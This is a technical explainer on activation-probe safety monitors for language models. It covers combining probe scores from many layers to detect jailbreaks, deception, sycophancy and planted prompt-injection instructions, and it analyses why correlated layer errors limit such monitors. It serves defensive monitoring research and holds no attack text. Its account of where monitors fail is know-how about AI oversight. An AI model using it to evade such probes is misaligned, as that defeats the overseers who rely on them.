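# Combining evidence from many layers of a neural network into one safety judgment

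## What it means to judge safety from many layers at once

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many processing steps called layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word. Anyone with access to the model can record the numbers passed between layers while it runs. A safety monitor can use these recordings to estimate whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is deceptive, or whether an AI agent has just read a web page containing a planted instruction.

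*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls such monitors a standard tool for watching language models in real time, and *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to classifiers of this kind at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They are attractive because they reuse internal state that the model computes anyway, which takes almost no extra computation. The monitor in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) matched medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. It reads only one of the model's 80 layers. The other 79 can also be read, so whoever designs a monitor has to decide whether and how to use them.

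### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Before the first layer, the model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer does, including looking back at earlier tokens. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at that layer and position. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model with 28 layers, it has 3,584 entries.

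Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the activation at layer 19 plus layer 20's output, which is a large part of why scores from different layers tend to rise and fall together.

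Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a weighted sum, with weights recomputed for every token. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied a small model with several parallel streams. They warn that most methods for inspecting activations assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are used in much of the research on safety monitors, keep the plain sum.

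### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations while the network itself stays unchanged. The linear kind multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s_\ell = \theta_\ell^\top h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_\ell}}.$$

Here $\theta_\ell$ holds the probe's weights and $b_\ell$ is a constant. The second formula converts the layer score $s_\ell$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, $\theta_\ell$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a case's activations lie along it.

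To find the weights, a researcher fits a logistic regression to activations from examples with known labels ($y=1$ for unsafe, $y=0$ for safe). The fit minimises the average of $-[y\log p_\ell + (1-y)\log(1-p_\ell)]$, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero. A class-mean probe requires no such fitting because it sets $\theta_\ell$ to the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one. A text has many tokens, so the monitor's designer must also choose whether to score the last token, average over all of them, or learn a weighting. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best choice depends on where the evidence is in the text. From here on, $s_\ell$ is the layer's score computed with the chosen method.

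The practice goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who attached probes to successive layers of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth, with one tiny increase along the way. No layer can hold information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, so they explained the improvement by arguing that deeper layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but a person could quickly recognize the danger only from the photograph.

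ResNet-50 had been trained on the same categories that the probes predicted, so its last layers could be expected to predict them best. But developers train a language model mainly to predict the next token, and its last layers serve that purpose. In nearly every task that *Layer by Layer* (2025) examined, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, likewise predicted factual errors best from intermediate layers in all five models they tried.

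### Measuring how well a score separates

Suppose a layer gives safe cases an average score of $\mu_0$ and unsafe cases an average of $\mu_1$, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ inside each group. The separation, which signal detection theory writes as d′, is

$$\delta_\ell = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}.$$

At $\delta_\ell=0$ the score is worthless. At 1 the two groups overlap heavily, and at 4 they hardly touch.

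Separation describes a layer in general. For a single case, the natural measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observed score is if the case is unsafe than if it is safe:

$$\Lambda_\ell = \log\frac{p(s_\ell \mid \text{unsafe})}{p(s_\ell \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Zero means that the score is not evidence either way. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the log-likelihood ratio is $\Lambda_\ell = \delta_\ell\,(z-\delta_\ell/2)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations the score lies above the safe average. With a separation of $\delta_\ell=2$, a case that scores exactly at the unsafe average has $z=2$ and $\Lambda_\ell=2$, so its score is about 7.4 times as probable from an unsafe case as from a safe one. Log-likelihood ratios are useful for combining layers because the ratios for separate pieces of evidence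 can be added when the evidence is independent within each class. Layers are far from independent, so simply adding their ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

Most papers on probes report neither quantity and instead give the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. But it averages over all possible thresholds, and a deployed monitor uses only one. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, that threshold has to be set so that the monitor flags very few safe cases. The measure that matters in practice is therefore the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as the share of unsafe cases the monitor catches when it flags 1% of safe ones.

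Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of unsafe prompts at a fixed false-positive rate. In a test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts, suppose monitor A scores 50 safe prompts above every unsafe prompt and the other 950 below every unsafe prompt. Its AUROC is 0.95. A false-positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms, but the 50 highest scores all belong to safe prompts, so the monitor catches no unsafe prompts. Monitor B scores 50 unsafe prompts below every safe prompt and the other 950 above every safe prompt. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches 95% of the unsafe prompts with no false alarms.

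Real monitors fall between these extremes, and the bell-curve case shows roughly where. In that case, the AUROC equals $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$ and the detection rate at 1% false positives equals $\Phi(\delta-2.33)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. A separation of $\delta = 2$ yields an AUROC of 0.92 but a detection rate of only 37%. Among 10,000 prompts of which 100 are unsafe, such a monitor catches 37 unsafe prompts, misses 63 and raises 99 false alarms.

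McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem with probes that detect high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could do substantial real-world harm. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes reach an AUROC of about 0.92. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe catches roughly 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best full language model they compared it with catches about 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models were reliable enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they proposed using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a method that needs more compute.

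### Known dangers and strange inputs

Everything so far assumes labelled examples of both kinds. A developer with thousands of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and thousands of ordinary requests can estimate both averages, fit a probe and compute log-likelihood ratios. The monitor then looks for what the known jailbreaks have in common.

Often the developer has only ordinary traffic, or worries about an attack that nobody has invented yet. With safe examples alone, the developer cannot estimate $\mu_1$, the separation between the classes, or the likelihood of an input under "unsafe". The developer can still measure how far a new input lies from the usual safe activations and flag it if the distance is large. This distance measures how unusual an input is rather than how unsafe it is. A harmless request in a rare language can lie very far from the safe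 average, while a fraudulent request in polite business English may lie close to it. Testing such a detector therefore still requires labelled unsafe cases, though building it does not. Rules for combining layers that work well with labelled data need not suit this task, since the most useful ones weight each layer by how well it separates the classes.

### Where the layers can come together

A monitor that reads $L$ layers can merge them at three points.

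The earliest point at which layers can be combined is the activations. Concatenation joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it. Wu and Wei tested an all-layer probe of the design that Anthropic uses in its Constitutional Classifiers++. On Qwen2.5-7B, it has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights, against 3,584 for a single-layer probe, and training the extra weights takes more data. When the two kinds of probe were trained to tell true statements from false ones on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the single-layer probe did better below about 9,100 labelled examples and the all-layer probe did better above that. The all-layer probe also scores every token, while the single-layer probe reads only the last, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers.

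Alternatively, each layer keeps its own probe and the monitor merges the scores into a fused score,

$$S = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, s_\ell .$$

The weights $w_\ell$ may be equal, follow from a formula, or come from a second model trained on the layer scores, which is called stacking. McKenzie and colleagues similarly combined two monitors, rather than two layers, by averaging a probe's score with a language model's score in uncertain cases. They noted that averaging assumes the two scores have comparable scales. The same problem arises with layers, since a score of 3 at layer 5 may be much stronger or weaker evidence than a score of 3 at layer 25.

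Finally, each layer can vote "safe" or "unsafe", and the monitor can flag a case if at least $k$ of the $L$ layers vote "unsafe". Voting limits the damage from one badly wrong layer, but it discards the strength of each layer's evidence. Suppose three independent layers have log-likelihood ratios of 3, −0.2 and −0.2, and each votes "unsafe" when its ratio is above zero. The majority votes "safe", even though the ratios sum to 2.6, which is odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of "unsafe".

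For linear probes, a weighted sum of layer scores is a special case of a probe on the concatenated activations, one in which layer $\ell$'s block of weights must be a multiple of $\theta_\ell$. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second stage has to learn 28 weights for the weighted sum and 100,352 for concatenation. The extra freedom could only help with unlimited labels, but safety teams rarely have those, and with limited labels it can lead to overfitting.

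### Why read more than one layer

The simplest alternative to combining layers is to use only the best one, but which layer is best varies. Bajwa and Poesio searched all 32 layers of one Llama model for three behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and found a different best layer for each. Dong and colleagues kept the task fixed, detecting planted instructions in what an agent reads, and varied the model.

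| What the probe detects | Model | Best layer | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| High stakes | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 | 39% | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Planted instructions | Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | Dong and colleagues |
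| Planted instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | Dong and colleagues |
| Planted instructions | Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | Dong and colleagues |
| Planted instructions | GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | Dong and colleagues |

The best layer differs even between models from the same family, and no rule of thumb such as "take the middle" fits every model in the table. *TRACE* (2026) shows the same variation for harmful answers, where the best layer was 20 in a Qwen model, 14 in a Llama model and 34 in an InternLM model. This is partly because different kinds of information become readable at different depths. Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed 25 models and found that the word a token belonged to was easiest to identify in the early layers, while its grammatical form was about equally readable at every depth.

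Dong and colleagues' practical reply is to test every layer on a small labelled set and keep the best one. This works as long as the labelled set resembles the data the monitor will be used on. Bajwa and Poesio ran such a search for deception. On their training data, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so they had almost no basis for choosing among the ten, and they took layer 12. On a separate set of role-play conversations, their best probe at that layer scored only 0.706. They did not test whether another layer would have done better there, and they could not have learned this from the training data.

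There is evidence that the choice of layer matters less than all this suggests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on 2,000 deception probes that differed in layer, training data, choice of tokens and system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation). Layer explained 2.7% of the variation in performance, compared with 70.6% for the system prompt; on Llama 3.3 70B, layer explained 5.8%. The main experiment covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it provides little evidence about the early layers where some of Dong and colleagues' probes did best. Still, if neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable, neither choosing the wrong one nor combining them will change performance much.

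Results that favour several layers are also hard to interpret because the monitors being compared can differ in other ways. *ForeSight* (2026) reports an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 73.1 for a multi-layer monitor and 59.9 for the best single-layer probe, but the multi-layer monitor also selects its features differently, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to using more layers. The probe labelled best scored slightly lower than a probe on the last layer (60.9), presumably because its layer was chosen using other data.

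Combining many layers may protect against picking the wrong one, and some layers may hold evidence that others lack. Both benefits depend on the combining rule. Which rule for combining many correlated layer readings catches the most unsafe cases at a tolerable false-positive rate, and does it still do so when the inputs no longer resemble the data used to develop it?

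## Why scores from different layers are strongly correlated

Layer 20 of a language model computes its activations only from layer 19's, so any information about the prompt in layer 20's activations was already present, in some form, in layer 19's.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data-processing inequality holds for any function $t$:

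$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Layer 20's activations are computed from all the activations after layer 19, so they hold at most as much information about the label ("safe" or "unsafe") as layer 19's do. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) states that any layer's output adds no information about the label once its input is known. Knowing the output usually doesn't make the input redundant in the same way, because a layer can permanently discard information. The same reasoning applies to every earlier layer, so all the layers together hold no more information about the label than the text itself.

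### What a later layer can still add

Probes can nevertheless improve with depth, as Alain and Bengio's did, because a linear probe can use only part of the information in an activation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the part that a limited predictor can use. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of predictors allowed, for example all linear probes. The usable information is

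$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The second expression is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach. For linear probes, the penalty is the one that logistic regression minimises. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for predicting without any input.

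Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message that holds full information about the sender's plans, though a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decryption makes the information usable, which they describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, as a computation that creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

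Information can also become harder to read in deeper layers, as Li and Subramani found for the identity of a word. In one model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, the accuracy of their linear probes fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Small neural networks trained on the same activations lost less accuracy, so the deeper layers still held some of the information that the linear probes missed.

Combining layers can still help. Suppose a request is unsafe when exactly one of two features, $a$ and $b$, is present, each coded as 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Layer 1 contains $a$ and $b$, and no linear probe on them does better than guessing. Layer 2 removes both and stores their product $ab$, which adds no information. A probe on layer 2 can recognise the cases with $ab=1$ as safe, but it can't separate the remaining cases, where the odds are two to one that a request is unsafe. A linear probe on both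 layers can compute $a+b-2ab$, which is 1 for every unsafe request and 0 for every safe one. This gain requires a single probe on the concatenated layers. If each layer has its own probe, the layer 1 score is no better than guessing, so averaging it with the layer 2 score doesn't help, whatever the weights.

The inequality covers the activations at all positions together, but many probes read a single token, usually the last. For these probes, a later layer can hold new information. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, can bring something to the last token at layer 20 that was elsewhere in the text at layer 19. This matters most when the evidence sits at a few positions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev, predicting factual errors from the prompt alone, found that a probe with learned token weights beat one that averaged the last layer over all positions by up to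 23.1 AUROC points.

### How similar the activations are

The usual measure of similarity between layers is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Run $n$ texts through the model, put one layer's activations in a matrix $X$ and another's in $Y$, with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

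where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. As *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) explains, 0 means completely dissimilar and 1 means identical apart from rotation and uniform scaling.

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed CKA for every pair of layers in 13 language models. They used 512 samples of web text, averaged each sample's activations over its tokens, and counted a pair as highly similar if its CKA was at least 0.8. The table shows the share of highly similar pairs in six of the models, calculated from the paper's counts.

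| Model | Layers | Similar neighbouring pairs | Similar distant pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 | 22% |

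Usama and Jung stress that similar pairs of distant layers outnumber similar pairs of neighbouring layers by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. This is mostly because there are many more distant pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, 96% of neighbouring pairs reach the similarity threshold, compared with only 36% of other pairs. Neighbouring layers are nearly always similar, but how far the similarity extends depends heavily on the model.

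Experiments that delete layers also suggest that layers are partly redundant. Usama and Jung cite Men and colleagues, who removed middle layers with little loss of performance, and Gromov and colleagues, who found that some models could do without up to half their layers after light retraining. They also cite Sun and colleagues' explanation that, in common designs, the deeper layers pass their input through almost unchanged. These findings concern general language ability, though, and a layer that hardly matters for predicting the next word could still change a safety probe's score.

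How similar two layers appear also depends on the measure. *xKV* (2025) compared the vectors that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stores for attention at each layer. Many pairs of layers had very high CKA but only modest cosine similarity, which compares the vectors token by token. CKA, unlike cosine similarity, is unaffected by rotation. A probe trained separately at each layer can rotate its weights to match, so CKA is the more relevant measure here.

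### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Even a very high CKA doesn't show that two layers' probes are redundant. Suppose that in both layers, one direction encodes text length and has a variance of 99, while a second encodes safety and has a variance of 1, with noise that is independent between the layers. The CKA is above 0.999 because the first direction dominates it, but the probes use only the second, so their errors are unrelated. Such complete independence is unlikely in a real residual stream, because noise from earlier layers stays in the sum, but the evidence about safety may well be a small part of the activation.

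Nor does a high correlation between the scores themselves settle the matter. Two good probes both give high scores to unsafe cases and low scores to safe ones, so on a mixed test set their scores correlate simply because both are right. If half the cases are unsafe, both layers have separation $\delta$, and the within-class correlation is $\rho$, the correlation over the whole set is

$$r=\frac{\delta^2/4+\rho}{\delta^2/4+1}.$$

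When $\delta=3$ and $\rho=0$, the scores correlate at 0.69, yet averaging them raises the separation from 3 to 4.24 and the detection rate at 1% false positives from 75% to 97%. When $\rho=0.9$, averaging raises the separation only to 3.08 and the detection rate only to 77%. Averaging helps less when the layers make the same mistakes, for example when layers 12 and 20 score the same safe prompts too high.

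The residual stream gives a reason to expect that they do. If the probes at two neighbouring layers use the same direction $\theta$, then, apart from a constant,

$$s_{\ell+1}=s_\ell+\theta^\top F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell).$$

Suppose that, within a class, the new term is independent of $s_\ell$ and has $q$ times its variance. The correlation between the two scores is then $1/\sqrt{1+q}$, which is still 0.9 when $q=0.23$. If each further layer adds the same amount of variance, the correlation with $s_\ell$ falls to 0.55 after ten layers. This model is rough because real probes use somewhat different directions at each layer, but it explains why neighbouring layers should share most of their errors and distant layers fewer.

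The probes also learn from the same examples. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled human experts whose opinions are weighted sums of the same cues plus individual noise. The correlation between the experts' opinions rises with the correlation between the cues and the similarity of the experts' weights, and falls as the individual noise grows. Probes on one model resemble these experts. For example, a harmless question about a murder in a novel contains words that are common in harmful requests. If every probe learned to give weight to those words, every probe will score the question too high, and averaging the scores won't remove the error.

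### The effective number of layers

Suppose $L$ layers all have separation $\delta$, and within each class every score has a variance of 1 and every pair of scores a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging leaves the distance between the class means at $\delta$. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{L^2}\big[L+L(L-1)\rho\big]=\frac{1+(L-1)\rho}{L}.$$

Dividing $\delta$ by the square root of this variance gives the fused separation:

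$$\delta_S=\delta\sqrt{L_{\text{eff}}},\qquad L_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}.$$

Averaging the scores from $n$ independent layers would give $\delta\sqrt n$, so $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent layers that would provide the same evidence. In this symmetric case, no other weighting of the scores does better than the plain average.

The result comes from research on consulting experts. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". As the number of layers $L$ grows, the equivalent number of independent layers $L_{\text{eff}}$ approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between layer scores.

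With 32 layers that each have a separation of 1.5, any one layer alone has an AUROC of 0.856 and catches 20% of unsafe cases at a 1% false positive rate.

| Within-class correlation ρ | Effective number of layers | Limit with infinitely many layers | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | none | 1.000 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 5 | 0.987 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2 | 0.930 | 41% |
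| 0.7 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 0.896 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.868 | 23% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the 32 layers provide as much evidence as 1.11 independent layers, and adding more layers would barely increase that. Lowering the correlation helps far more. At 0.5, two layers provide as much evidence as 1.33 independent layers, which is more than any number of layers could provide at 0.9.

Adding a weaker layer can therefore help more than adding a stronger one. Averaging two layers that each have a separation of 1.5 and have a correlation of 0.95 gives a separation of 1.52. If the second layer is replaced by one with a separation of only 1.2 but a correlation of 0.4 with the first, the average reaches 1.61. Broomell and Budescu report the same result from Hogarth's work on human experts, where adding people who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate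 individuals.

### Many layers as many witnesses

When all 32 layers score a prompt as unsafe, it is tempting to treat them like 32 witnesses who tell the same story. That argument has three premises:

1. Each layer's score is evidence about whether the prompt is unsafe.
2. Within each class, the errors of different layers are independent.
3. Independent evidence accumulates, so the separation grows with $\sqrt L$.

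Scores from different layers are strongly correlated because they come from one pass of one model over one prompt, and the probes usually share their training examples too. If the scores were independent, 32 layers with a separation of 1.5 each would reach a combined separation of 8.5 (1.5 × √32), which would leave practically no errors. Many layers do reach 1.5 individually, at least on data like the training set, but the combined figure doesn't hold when their scores are correlated.

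The formula shows how strong the combined evidence is when all layers agree. If the scores are normally distributed with equal correlations and every layer has the same log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, the correct combined log-likelihood ratio is $L_{\text{eff}}\Lambda$. For $\Lambda=1$ and the 32 layers at $\rho=0.9$, that is 1.11, or odds of about 3 to 1. Adding the log-likelihood ratios as if the layers were independent gives 32, or odds of about 79 trillion to 1.

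Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested a parallel argument about repeated answers. They used teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, drawn from 15 open models, to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if errors had been unbiased and independent on each question. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.10 independent answers.

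In their analysis, the copies' deviations from the model's average answer to a given question were almost uncorrelated, so the copies did answer independently. But the model's average answer was wrong, and every copy shared that error. A prompt that misleads a model's layers would likewise introduce a shared error into their scores. This error is a bias on that one prompt and appears as correlation across many prompts. Answers from different models still had errors correlated at 0.591, so 30 of them were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

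### One layer entered ten times

One way to test how a combining rule handles redundancy is to enter one layer ten times and check whether the verdict changes. The copies contain no new evidence, so the verdict should stay the same. Suppose three layers are independent within each class and have log-likelihood ratios of 1.0 for layer A, −0.8 for B and −0.7 for C. Each rule flags a case when its result is above zero, except the vote, which needs a majority.

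| Rule | A, B and C once each | A ten times, B and C once |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.5, safe | 8.5, unsafe |
| Average | −0.17, safe | 0.71, unsafe |
| Majority vote | 1 of 3, safe | 10 of 12, unsafe |
| Maximum | 1.0, unsafe | 1.0, unsafe |
| Weights that allow for correlation | −0.5, safe | −0.5, safe |

With ten copies of A, the sum, the average and the vote all give the opposite result, and the sum gives odds of about 4,900 to 1. The maximum passes the test because it uses only the highest score, which is also why it flags the case both times. A rule that accounts for the correlations splits A's original weight among the ten copies. This agrees with the result in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) that any number of identical experts are no more accurate than one.

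Stacking falls in between. If the second model's training penalises squared weights, giving A a total weight of $w$ adds a penalty of $w^2$ when A appears once. If the same total is spread evenly over ten copies, the penalty is $10\,(w/10)^2=w^2/10$. Training therefore tends to give A more total weight when it is duplicated, although the evidence is the same.

Averaging scores from many similar layers is close to counting one layer several times. Usama and Jung describe an early group of layers, a large middle block with high mutual similarity, and a late group. If 20 of 32 layers belong to such a block and their probes make nearly the same errors, an equal-weight average gives five eighths of the weight to what is almost a single measurement. An error shared by those probes can outweigh correct scores from all the other layers.

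### Published correlations between layer scores

How serious the problem is for safety monitors depends on $\rho$. A literature search found no published within-class correlations between layers for safety probes on language models. The value of 0.9 used above is therefore an illustration, and the CKA figures cannot replace a measurement of $\rho$.

The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) scores how unusual an image is at each layer, relative to normal images of one category, and maps the correlations between layers without giving numbers. Consecutive layers were strongly correlated in both networks tested, ResNet34 and DenseNet, especially towards the end of the network. The correlation faded quickly with distance in ResNet34 but extended to distant layers in DenseNet, where each layer directly receives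 the outputs of many earlier ones. The pattern was similar across datasets but varied greatly with the type of score. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) measured the size of each layer's gradients in image generators and also found strong correlation between adjacent layers and a quick decline with distance. If language-model probes behave like this, a few widely spaced layers would provide most of the benefit of using every layer.

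Measuring $\rho$ for a language-model monitor takes no new experiment. A developer who has stored the layer scores can correlate each pair of layers among the safe cases alone, then among the unsafe cases alone. Where a paper reports only performance, a reader can run the formula backwards:

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\left(\frac{\delta_S}{\delta}\right)^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{L/L_{\text{eff}}-1}{L-1}.$$

For example, if averaging the scores from 32 equally accurate layers raised the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.90, the layers would be equivalent to 1.46 independent ones, and the average within-class correlation between their scores would be about 0.67. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the layers are equally accurate.

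## Fusion rules from sensor networks

The theory of combining several detectors grew out of military surveillance, where radar, sonar and infrared sensors watch for the same target. In the simplest arrangement described in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), each sensor sends a message to a fusion centre, which decides whether the target is there. The message is often a single yes or no, because battery power and radio bandwidth are limited. In a multi-layer monitor, the probes correspond to the sensors and an unsafe prompt to the target.

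*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) still lists the likelihood-ratio test, the Chair–Varshney rule and several kinds of voting among the field's methods. The Chair–Varshney rule and the usual argument for voting assume that the sensors' errors are independent, but errors from different layers of a neural network are not.

### The likelihood-ratio test

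Put the $L$ layer scores for one prompt into a vector $s$. The likelihood-ratio test flags the prompt when

$$\frac{p(s\mid\text{unsafe})}{p(s\mid\text{safe})}>\lambda,$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ sets the false-positive rate. Both densities are joint, so they describe how probable the whole combination of scores is, including the way the layers vary together.

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule based on the same scores catches more unsafe cases at the same false-positive rate than a threshold on the likelihood ratio, $p(s\mid\text{unsafe})/p(s\mid\text{safe})$. Flagging a combination of scores $s$ adds $p(s\mid\text{safe})$ to the false-positive rate and $p(s\mid\text{unsafe})$ to the detection rate, so the ratio measures how much detection is gained per unit of false-positive rate. The best rule therefore flags the combinations with the highest ratios until the false-positive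 rate reaches its limit.

The proof takes two lines. Let $\varphi^*(s)$ be 1 where the test flags and 0 elsewhere, and let $\varphi(s)$ describe any other rule with a false-positive rate no higher than the test's. For every $s$,

$$\big(\varphi^*(s)-\varphi(s)\big)\big(p(s\mid\text{unsafe})-\lambda\,p(s\mid\text{safe})\big)\ge 0,$$

because the test flags wherever the second bracket is positive and doesn't flag where it is negative. Summing over all $s$ gives

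$$P_D^*-P_D\;\ge\;\lambda\,(P_F^*-P_F)\;\ge\;0,$$

where $P_D$ is a detection rate, $P_F$ is a false-positive rate and the star marks the test. A designer who puts costs on misses and false alarms, and knows how common unsafe prompts are, arrives at the same test with a different $\lambda$.

The theorem assumes that the joint densities are known, but with 32 layers and only ten bins per score, there are $10^{32}$ combinations to estimate. Practical rules replace the joint density with something that requires estimating far fewer numbers, and they differ mainly in what they assume about correlation between the scores.

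### Yes/no votes from independent layers

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, solved the case in which each sensor sends one bit and the errors are independent. Let $u_\ell$ be 1 if layer $\ell$ votes "unsafe" and 0 if it votes "safe", and let $P_{D,\ell}$ and $P_{F,\ell}$ be that layer's detection rate and false-positive rate. Under independence, the probability of a set of votes is the product of the separate probabilities, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum:

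$$\Lambda=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[u_\ell\log\frac{P_{D,\ell}}{P_{F,\ell}}+(1-u_\ell)\log\frac{1-P_{D,\ell}}{1-P_{F,\ell}}\right].$$

Suppose layer A flags 80% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones, while layers B and C each flag 60% of unsafe prompts and 20% of safe ones. A flag from A multiplies the odds that the prompt is unsafe by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and no flag from B or C multiplies them by 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. If only A flags the prompt, the likelihood ratio is 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 in favour of "unsafe", although a majority vote would give "safe". Switching A's output from no flag to flag raises the log-likelihood ratio by 4.33, and switching B's raises it by 1.79, so A's output counts about 2.4 times as much.

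If all layers have the same two rates, every vote has the same weight, so only the number of "unsafe" votes matters. The rule then reduces to the $k$-of-$L$ vote, which engineers call the counting rule. Viswanathan and Varshney cite examples in which even identical sensors do best with different thresholds, though a shared threshold usually performs almost as well.

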